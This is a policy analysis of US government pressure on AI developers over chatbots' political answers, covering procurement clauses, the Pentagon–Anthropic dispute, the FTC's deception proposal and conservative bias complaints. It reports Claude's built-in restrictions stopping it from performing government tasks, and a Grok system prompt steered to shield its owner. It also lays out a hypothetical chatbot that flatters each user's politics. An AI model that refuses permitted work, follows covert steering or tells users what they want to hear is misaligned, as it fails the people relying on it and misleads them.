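M-26-04 exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, and AI that contractors use for their own administration. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they should also add the requirements to existing contracts, and do so before extending them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

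Vought also told agencies to describe the requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". That wording makes it easier for an agency to terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. It could also expose a vendor to a fraud claim, because the False Claims Act penalises contractors who knowingly make false statements that are material to payment. A vendor therefore has good reason to describe its tests cautiously instead of promising that its model is neutral.

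### How the GSA's clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, turned the principles into a standard clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in one respect. It banned contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. It also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. If an official had asked for a one-sided speech, the vendor could have broken the ban on refusals by declining, and arguably the ban on partisan judgments by complying.

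The GSA published a revised draft in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reported that the revision still required contractors to ensure models followed the principles. Agencies could also test models without warning. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a contractor.

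Many contractors objected that they don't make the models they sell. A company might build a document-search tool on a model from OpenAI or Google and have no say in how the developer trained it. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, wrote that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells data software that can run other companies' models, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule completely (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Commenters also complained that the term "unbiased AI principles" was too vague.

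The GSA issued its clause at the end of September as a deviation from its existing regulations, so agencies could use it before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, compared the clause with the June draft and found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, as had the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments.

| | First draft, early 2026 | June 2026 draft | Clause as issued |
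|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that models follow the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage that the contracting officer sets | At most 25% of the affected order |

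These changes both help and hurt contractors. Under the final clause, a company that loses a $2 million order for breaking the rules owes at most $500,000 in removal costs. Contractors must make "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, but they don't have to guarantee how someone else's model behaves.

However, the government kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend a model without waiting for a performance problem. A contractor could lose business over a quality that the clause no longer requires it to avoid. Officials have at least as much discretion as before, even though the contractor's duty is now worded more neutrally.

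Trump's order still requires agencies to put both principles into their contracts, so some may need to add the neutrality language back. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, told buyers in a memo of 20 October 2026 that compliance was mandatory and gave them three templates. One helps officials choose which documents to request, another lists what vendors should submit, and the third provides contract language. Buyers can adapt the templates to the context and risk of each purchase, so two branches of the armed forces could ask for quite different evidence about the same model.

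### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used far more severe measures against Anthropic in a dispute over what the military may do with a model, not whether its answers lean left or right. The dispute is relevant to political outputs because it tests how harshly the government can treat a developer that rejects its terms.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon reportedly insisted on using it for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). After negotiations failed, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Reuters' *US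 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic put its losses at billions of dollars.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures before her, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. These included Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

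On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's other designation, two to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives practical reasons for excluding Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

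The judges also disagreed about what "supply chain risk" means. The law covers anyone who may "sabotage", insert unwanted functions into or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar threats in mind. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that the law was meant for people who subvert products by deception. CCIA warns that the majority's reading could make openly negotiated licence terms count as a security risk.

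One view is that the government punished a critic, and the other is that it declined to rely on a supplier whose terms it could not accept. The evidence of punishment is strongest for the measures that Lin blocked. A buyer that worries about one supplier's restrictions doesn't need to stop its contractors from using that supplier for unrelated work. Trump and Hegseth had also publicly accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. The exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems is easier to defend, because a military has an interest in software that won't reject a command halfway through an operation. But ending the contract would have met much of that concern.

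If the appeals court's definition survives, the Pentagon could try to apply it to a model that refuses political requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that excluding the model was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. That would be much harder to show for a lopsided answer about taxes than for a refusal during a military operation.

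On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, which it argued leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the same court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending on 20 November.

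### The FTC's deception theory

Purchasing rules apply only to what the government buys, and the July 2025 order states that the federal government should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market. Trump moved closer to such regulation in December 2025 with a second order, which told the FTC to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC announced a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026 and invited comments until the end of the month (FTC, 2026).

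The FTC reasons that companies advertise AI as a way to solve users' problems, so people reasonably expect accurate answers, and a company that secretly steers a model towards a political aim breaks that implied promise. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's central claim that companies steering outputs towards "unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive people unless they add adequate disclaimers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices, not ordinary mistakes, and that a company could avoid liability by disclosing the steering prominently enough to change what users expect. A line buried in the terms of service might not suffice.

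This theory is strongest when a company advertises one thing and secretly instructs its model to do another. In February 2025, someone at xAI told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. The FTC quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" in its footnotes. If a company deliberately gave such an instruction while making that claim, a regulator could compare the instruction with the advertisement without having to decide whether Musk spreads misinformation. The FTC already brings cases over false claims about what AI products can do, so this version of the theory modestly extends existing practice.

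The FTC's version is broader. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the proposal applies to claims about models, not to statements by them, so a company could openly sell a "woke" chatbot. But the FTC also suggests that nearly every AI company has implicitly promised answers free of ideology. Moriarty, who once advised a Democratic FTC chair, compares this with a theory the commission rejected in an earlier case. Its staff had argued that offering a product for sale implied it was reasonably safe, and the commissioners replied that such reasoning would expand what counts as deception "virtually without limits".

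Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that consumers may have no such expectation. The FTC cites no survey of what people expect, and companies advertise different qualities. Anthropic, for instance, describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", while xAI makes a different promise for Grok. The groups also argue that a model has no unaltered, truthful state that a developer could restore. Raw models are unsuitable for most uses, and post-training always involves choosing which answers are better. They are right about this, but it doesn't excuse a developer that lies about a specific choice.

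Another objection is that the FTC would have to judge the answers itself. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, recall that in 2004 the activist group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman declined because the FTC could not evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news itself. Encyclopedias have also long promised accuracy and impartiality without the FTC checking their articles for bias. Szóka and colleagues, who work for a technology policy think tank, conclude that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". Their argument is convincing for a general slogan, but less so when a company denies having given an instruction that investigators then find in its system prompt.

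The proposal warns about developers who correct supposed "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", examples as one-sided as those in the July 2025 order. The three digital rights groups say the government is signalling that it disfavours one side of a debate, and that a later commission could apply the same reasoning to what models say about climate science or vaccines. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting discrimination makes a model less accurate. For example, if a lender's model underrates reliable borrowers from one group, correcting the error makes its predictions more accurate.

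That dispute is central to the proposal's treatment of state law. Colorado's original AI law required companies to guard against discriminatory results in decisions such as hiring and lending. The FTC argues that such duties could push developers to distort outputs, and that federal law overrides any state law that forces a company to deceive people. Colorado has since replaced the law, but the FTC has similar concerns about the new version. Its argument for overriding either version is weak, because a company can obey Colorado's law without deceiving anyone if it discloses what it did. Colorado's rules also concern decisions about jobs and loans, and have little to do with how a chatbot answers political questions.

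The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August 2026. Even a final statement would not have the force of law, and the FTC would have to persuade a court in each case. It could still influence developers before any court ruled, since answering an investigation is expensive and the standard is vague. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that this would encourage jawboning, because a company unsure what is allowed has a reason to do what officials seem to want.

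They suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts instead. Because these prompts already exist, a company could publish them without having to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Publishing the prompts would have exposed the February 2025 instruction to Grok, but it would not reveal a slant that comes from training.

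### Whether a model's answers are speech

Developers' main legal defence is *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said that a state may not override a platform's editorial choices to get a better balance of opinions. A developer also chooses what to include and leave out when it writes principles and rates answers. If the First Amendment protects a feed made of other people's posts, it presumably also protects a company that writes a conservative or liberal constitution for its model. *Moody* should therefore be a strong defence against a law requiring chatbots to be politically balanced.

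The government has more power over the models it buys, because it can generally choose what to purchase. The three digital rights groups accept that the July 2025 order "may well be permissible" for models that agencies use themselves. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), when it ruled that the government could not use funding conditions to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. An agency could probably demand a neutral system prompt for the models its own staff use, but it would be on weaker legal ground if it refused to buy from any company that sold a left-leaning chatbot to the public.

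*Moody* does not protect false advertising either, which is why the FTC presents its proposal as a rule about what companies claim. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that misleading commercial statements have no First Amendment protection. Developers would probably reply that the FTC is using advertising law to regulate the answers themselves.

Courts haven't settled whether those answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, although she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the Constitution protects decisions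 that a company leaves to AI, because a human may not have made the choice. Lin's ruling for Anthropic doesn't settle this, since it protected the company's statements about AI safety, not Claude's output.

Whether the First Amendment protects a model's output may depend on how people use the model. ACLU (2026) told the FTC that some uses of AI involve protected speech or editorial activity and others do not. An essay about abortion looks like speech, while a score used to decide who gets a loan looks more like conduct. Political answers are much closer to the essay than to the loan score.

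Relying on the First Amendment also makes it harder for developers to dismiss a slanted answer as an accident, because the defence presents a model's answers as the company's own editorial judgment. OpenAI called such biases "bugs, not features" in 2023. A company can consistently argue that it chose its principles and that some answers fail to follow them, but the First Amendment defence is weaker for those answers than for the principles.

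### Inquiries from Congress and the states

Elected officials have mostly raised chatbot bias in letters. In March 2025 Jim Jordan extended his House investigation of social media to AI, writing to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration to find out whether it had pressed them to make AI models censor lawful speech. He did not write to xAI, which belonged to Musk, then a senior adviser to Trump.

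In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might violate the state's consumer protection law, a year before the FTC proposed a similar theory. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly refused to produce a ranking. Such a ranking is largely a matter of opinion, so the case shows how easily a law against deception can be used to challenge a political judgment. Missouri had previously led the *Murthy* lawsuit against government pressure on platforms.

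In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made a stronger complaint to Google, that its Gemma model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. She called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google replied that Gemma was meant for developers, not for factual questions, and removed it from AI Studio within days. As with Robby Starbuck's complaint against Meta, one false allegation doesn't show political bias, because models also invent accusations against people with no connection to politics.

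Democrats have mainly feared that political pressure would tilt chatbots to the right. Soon after Trump signed the July 2025 order, Senator Edward Markey urged leading developers to resist it, arguing that the order gave them a financial incentive to avoid answers that might upset the administration. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's decision to award xAI a contract worth up to $200 million after Grok's antisemitic posts.

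Grok is an early test of whether officials will apply the principles to both sides. In August 2025 Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked Vought's office to bar it from federal use, arguing that it was neither truthful nor neutral. The next month the GSA announced a deal offering Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. The GSA made similarly cheap deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models critics on the right accuse of leaning left, so the Grok deal alone doesn't prove favouritism. The results of the government's own tests would be better evidence, if it used the same questions and passing score for every model.

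Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control its committees from January 2027. Judging by their earlier letters, they may ask for those test results, for records of any model that an agency suspended over "unsolicited ideological content", and for messages between the White House and developers. The last request would be much like Jordan's, with the parties reversed. They will still be in office when M-26-04 is due to expire in December 2027, but the budget office will decide whether to renew it.

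## Which platform dynamics are likely to recur for AI developers

Some of the officials who fought over social media moderation, including Jim Jordan, now make similar complaints about AI developers. The differences between a chatbot and a feed affect which parts of the platforms' last ten years are likely to recur for those developers.

### How chatbots differ from platforms

In December 2025 Carozza and Nossel compared the social media and AI industries. Besides the difference in who is speaking, they point to a legal one: legal experts largely agree that Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts, won't protect what a language model writes. They also consider AI companies' content rules far too thin. Meta AI's use policy ran to just over three pages, compared with about 80 pages of rules for Meta's social networks. Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object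 to a false or harmful answer, get a reply, and reach a human in severe cases.

Their comparison is more useful on safety than on politics. Most of their examples concern suicide, defamation or disinformation, and they say almost nothing about accusations that a chatbot favours one party. Their page counts also leave out the documents that matter most to such accusations, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the model should answer. The use policies they count mainly tell customers what they may do with a model. Their case for outside oversight may be right, but both of them sit on a board that provides it.

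Outsiders can test a chatbot much more easily than a social media feed, a difference Carozza and Nossel don't discuss. Nobody outside Twitter could rerun its experiment with chronological timelines, but anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University ran this kind of test for a chapter of a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). They used software to turn news headlines into opinion questions, then asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to write social media posts arguing each side. Neither model refused. But when the researchers requested posts answering "no" on 19 issues, both models wrote a "yes" post 22% of the time. When they requested "yes" posts, OpenAI's model wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek's 13%. Greene and Shapiro published their questions, so critics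 can repeat the test.

Answers also vary with the user and the wording, so two honest testers can get opposite results. When Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes in 2025, most that first declined a question answered it after one or two reminders to pick an option. A tester who stopped at the first reply would have recorded a refusal instead of an opinion.

A platform's treatment of one political side results from millions of separate decisions, but an AI developer can change what every user reads by editing one system prompt. A correction can reach everyone just as quickly. After xAI changed how Grok handled claims that Elon Musk spreads misinformation, The Decoder found that the chatbot questioned the definition of misinformation much as Musk does.

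Developers are also more exposed than platforms to lawsuits and government pressure. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, reports that Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, after settling with Meta, over criminal accusations he said its models had invented. If a Facebook user had made up the accusations, Section 230 would probably have protected Facebook. Governments are large customers for AI models, so an official who dislikes a model's answers can threaten a contract without a new law.

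### The Media Research Center's complaints

The Media Research Center says its mission includes combating "censorship" by the media and large technology companies, and it collects reports from people who believe those companies have censored them. It now makes similar complaints about chatbots. Its president, David Bozell, told Fox News in 2026, "We're watching the next phase of media bias unfold in real time."

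The MRC usually asks several chatbots a short question and publishes the answers it objects to. In July 2025 its researchers asked seven chatbots to say in one word whether Trump was a good president, and asked the same about other leaders, according to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*, on the MRC's own site. A one-word answer leaves no room for balance, so the test mostly shows which verdict a model gives when pressed for one.

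One complaint the Media Research Center (MRC) published in 2026 concerned Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist whom a gunman killed in September 2025. MRC researchers asked ChatGPT about the assassination on four consecutive days in December 2025, and ChatGPT repeatedly denied that it had happened. That is a serious error, and asking on four days makes it less likely to be a fluke. But a model that answers from older training text without searching the web can miss any recent event. To show political bias, the researchers would also have needed to ask about equally recent news that mattered mainly to the left.

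Fox News made a similar complaint about Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Maine. It asked three chatbots for the latest major developments involving Platner and reported that they "largely ignored" his old offensive Reddit posts. ChatGPT's answer included the fact that the posts were back at the centre of the campaign, but not their contents. Fox reported no comparison with answers about a Republican facing a similar scandal. Google replied that it designs Gemini to give neutral responses that favour no ideology or candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

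A longer dispute began on 3 September 2026, when *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler* (Pariseau, 2026) reported that AI models had placed Trump among the greatest threats to democracy. OpenAI said this "shouldn't happen" and that it had designed ChatGPT to be "objective by default". *OpenAI's ChatGPT pivots after previously putting Trump alongside Putin as top threats* (Flood, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers differed after Fox asked about the study. OpenAI may have changed something, or the model may have answered differently by chance. Asking many times before and after would have helped to show which.

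Six days later, MRC researchers asked ChatGPT to find the Fox article. It said it could not browse past conversations or retrieve specific articles, and it denied having compared Trump to Hitler. *ChatGPT Erases History, Hides Its Previous Response Comparing Trump to Hitler* (Moon, 2026) called this an attempt to "bury the evidence". But a chatbot normally has no access to what it told other users, and without a web search it can't find a week-old article. The denial was wrong, but it is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI was hiding something.

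On election day that November, the MRC asked six models whether people should have to show photo ID to vote. In *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say ‘No’ to Photo ID*, Ruiz (2026) objected that most Americans support the requirement. ChatGPT's answer is a fair example of a model taking a side on a contested policy, but the other five models did not say no.

The MRC also objects when models decline to take a side. Ruiz's *Leftist AI Models Refuse to Endorse Free Speech Week for Americans* (2026) makes that complaint in its title. Ruiz's *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO* (2026) criticises Claude for not saying which midterm tactic was dirtier, a Democrat's endorsement of a Republican or Democrats' reported recruitment of a candidate with the same name as a Republican senator.

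These complaints resemble the old ones about platforms because they present striking cases without a matched case from the other side. The MRC has sometimes offered a comparison. In October 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT blamed Republicans both for that year's government shutdown, when they had a majority, and for the one in 2013, when the MRC described them as the minority. The comparison is imperfect because Republicans controlled the House in both years. Still, the *Washington Post*'s finding that GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided of six models supports the MRC's general charge against ChatGPT better than the MRC's own method does.

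### What is likely to carry over

Screenshots are likely to keep spreading faster than audits. Anyone can post a bad answer within a minute, while an audit takes weeks and usually produces a percentage. Chatbot users can also screenshot both halves of a comparison, as people did with the Trump and Biden poems, whereas Facebook users could screenshot a removal notice but not the similar posts that Facebook had left up. Because answers vary, even a model that rarely slants its answers will give some users a bad one. If 100,000 people each ask one political question and 1% of the answers are slanted, about 1,000 people will have a slanted answer to post. Accurate answers can spread this way too. On 29 September 2026, the day Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted the chatbot's statement that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, according to The Straits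 Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). This prediction would be wrong if most prominent accusations over the next two years came from repeated tests with published questions.

Concessions probably won't end accusations of bias. Facebook's concessions to conservatives did not visibly reduce their suspicion. An AI developer can correct an answer much faster than Facebook could rewrite its rules, but critics can also compare the old and new answers within minutes. When OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5, the Media Research Center (MRC) called this a "startling admission" and told the company to start over. In 2026 the MRC treated ChatGPT's changed answers about Trump as the start of a cover-up. Ordinary users may be easier to satisfy than organised critics. Developers would have escaped this pattern if critics like the MRC publicly accepted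 a developer's correction, or if Republicans' trust in one chatbot rose after a well-publicised change while their trust in its competitors stayed flat.

People are also likely to keep assuming that unequal outcomes are intentional, because they can count outcomes but can't see motives. This suspicion is more natural with chatbots than with social media, since the company's own model wrote the words. In August 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, published a study in which five chatbots rated 26 think tanks. The chatbots gave centre-left think tanks an average of 3.4 out of 5 for objectivity and right-leaning ones 1.8, and MRC Free Speech America (2025) described the chatbots as targeting the right. Musk's Grok showed the same preference as its competitors, so the owners' politics are a poor explanation. The left makes this kind of complaint too. *How AI Candidate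 Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers* (Labandibar, 2026) objects that ChatGPT's "neutral" comparisons favour incumbents because they have longer records to describe, though that would hurt a Republican challenger just as much. The prediction would fail if critics routinely dropped the charge of intent when matched tests and published instructions didn't support it.

Governments will probably keep pressing developers, and their demands will probably change with the party in power. Developers may be able to comply just by editing a system prompt. When Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, challenged chatbots for ranking Trump last on antisemitism, his office said it was guarding against "politically motivated censorship" and cited its own lawsuit over federal pressure on platforms. The law professor Evelyn Douek told Platformer, in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize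 Trump*, that officials who send letters like Bailey's often don't mainly aim to win in court. The letters can also turn up embarrassing internal emails. FIRE believes the threat put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers, although no lawsuit followed. Pressure is less certain to change models much, since the *Post* still found most of them leaning left in June 2026. If Democrats leave chatbots' political answers alone after taking over the congressional committees in January 2027, the expectation that each party will press developers when it gains power will look wrong.

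It is uncertain whether AI developers will hand political judgements to outsiders, as Meta did. A platform can refer a post to a board after someone publishes it, but a chatbot answers within seconds, so outsiders would have to judge its rules, sources or test results instead. The developer would probably also remain liable for the answer. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says that ChatGPT now takes American voting information from Democracy Works, an outside group that compiles it with state and local election officials. Polling places and deadlines have correct answers, so they are much easier to delegate than a question about abortion. OpenAI also set up an election "war room" before the midterms, but it focused on rogue models and misuse, according to *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026). The Oversight Board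 has tested chatbots itself, according to PBS, but it can't order OpenAI or Google to change an answer. Developers will probably delegate facts before they delegate disputes over values. A developer that let an outside panel make binding decisions about contested political answers would disprove this prediction.

AI developers are unlikely to make their chatbots avoid politics completely. Meta could recommend fewer political posts without most users knowing what they had missed, but when a chatbot refuses a question, the user notices at once and can try a competitor. The MRC complained in January 2025 that Gemini would not answer basic questions about Trump's inauguration, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Since then, Meta has reported fewer refusals, and Gemini has mostly given both sides when the *Post* asked it open questions. Developers are more likely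 to stop their chatbots from giving verdicts than from discussing politics. The America.gov chatbot is a partial exception. It said that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the 2020 result, then declined to discuss past elections a day later. It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, and it is unclear whether officials had changed its settings. A clear rise in refusals across several leading models before the 2028 election would show that avoiding politics is more attractive to developers than it now seems.

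### Answering that the evidence is lopsided

A platform accused of punishing one side more can reply that this side broke the rules more often, and the Twitter suspension study gave that reply some support. A developer whose chatbot argues for one side can say that the evidence favours that side, but it can't point to users' conduct.

This reply works well for the question America.gov first answered, whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 election. The chatbot relied on official assessments, which anyone can examine without using the model. An answer that gave both sides equal support would have misled users, even though the accurate answer pleased Democrats.

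A developer could still apply this standard unfairly. Suppose it tests a model on 50 well-established facts that are awkward for Republicans and 50 that are awkward for Democrats. The model states 48 of the first 50 plainly but only 35 of the second 50, and adds unnecessary doubts to the rest. None of its answers is false, yet it treats the two sides unequally. If the model stated 48 plainly for each side, the developer would have a good defence, even if users happened to ask more about the facts that embarrass Republicans.

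The developer also has to show that it is relying on evidence, not just on the most common view in its training text. An argument may appear in many articles only because its supporters publish the most.

The reply doesn't work for the MRC's question about photo ID. Parts of the dispute are factual, such as how often people impersonate other voters and how many eligible voters lack an ID. Suppose research showed that impersonation was extremely rare and that ID laws hardly reduced turnout. Opponents would cite the first finding and supporters the second. Even if everyone accepted both, people would still disagree about how much inconvenience to impose for public confidence in elections. Research can't justify ChatGPT's "no", and popular support for photo ID wouldn't make "yes" a fact. A model can report both findings and explain why people weigh them differently.

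A developer can therefore defend one-sided answers on fraud more easily than one-sided answers on voter ID. But critics will often dispute which kind of question is at issue, as they do with platforms' bans on vaccine misinformation.

### Whether disputes about chatbots could settle more easily

There is a reasonable case for optimism. The *Post* shared its full code, as The Decoder noted, and Brookings published its chatbots' individual quiz answers. Critics and developers could agree on questions in advance, run them many times and check each other's results, which was never possible with Facebook's internal ranking data. People in both parties also perceive a left slant, so there is some agreement about the problem. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that developers can prompt many models to give more neutral answers that more users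 trust.

A chatbot also avoids a conflict built into social media feeds, where promoting a conservative politician's post moves other posts down. It can add a missing conservative argument to an answer and keep the liberal one, though the answer will be a few sentences longer.

But sharing a test doesn't make people agree on what it should measure. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government. Forum AI's overall failure rate of 90% and OpenAI's bias rate of under 0.01% came from quite different definitions. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center objected to OpenAI's method because rewriting a question with a liberal or conservative slant changes the question, so the answers shouldn't necessarily match. Developers can also train a model to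 do well on any test they have seen.

A developer could try to satisfy everyone by adapting answers to each user's politics. This has some legitimate uses. A conservative preparing for a debate may want conservative arguments, and most people find an explanation easier to follow when it addresses their own concerns. Letting users openly choose a viewpoint, which OpenAI's Model Spec already allows, would give them less reason to complain that a company was imposing its own.

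A chatbot could tell each side what it wants to hear. Suppose it has learned from past conversations that one user is conservative and another is liberal, and it tells the conservative that requiring photo ID to vote protects confidence in elections and the liberal that it burdens poor voters. Both may well rate the chatbot as fair, although each has heard only half the argument. A user satisfaction survey would miss this, so a test that measures neutrality by approval should show people on both sides the same answer.

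Developers may have a commercial reason to let this happen, because some research finds that users prefer models that share their beliefs. Users may also not notice it. In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed more than 50 regular users of AI in the United States and India, and found that they generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. The sample was small and included only regular users, so the findings are weak evidence about the wider public.

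Adapted answers would also make chatbots harder to audit. A researcher with a new account can't see the answers a model generates for someone whose politics it has inferred over months of conversation. Auditors would need simulated users with long histories, or volunteers willing to share their own conversations, much as researchers now study social media feeds. They could ask the same factual question for users with different politics and check whether the answers contain the same facts.
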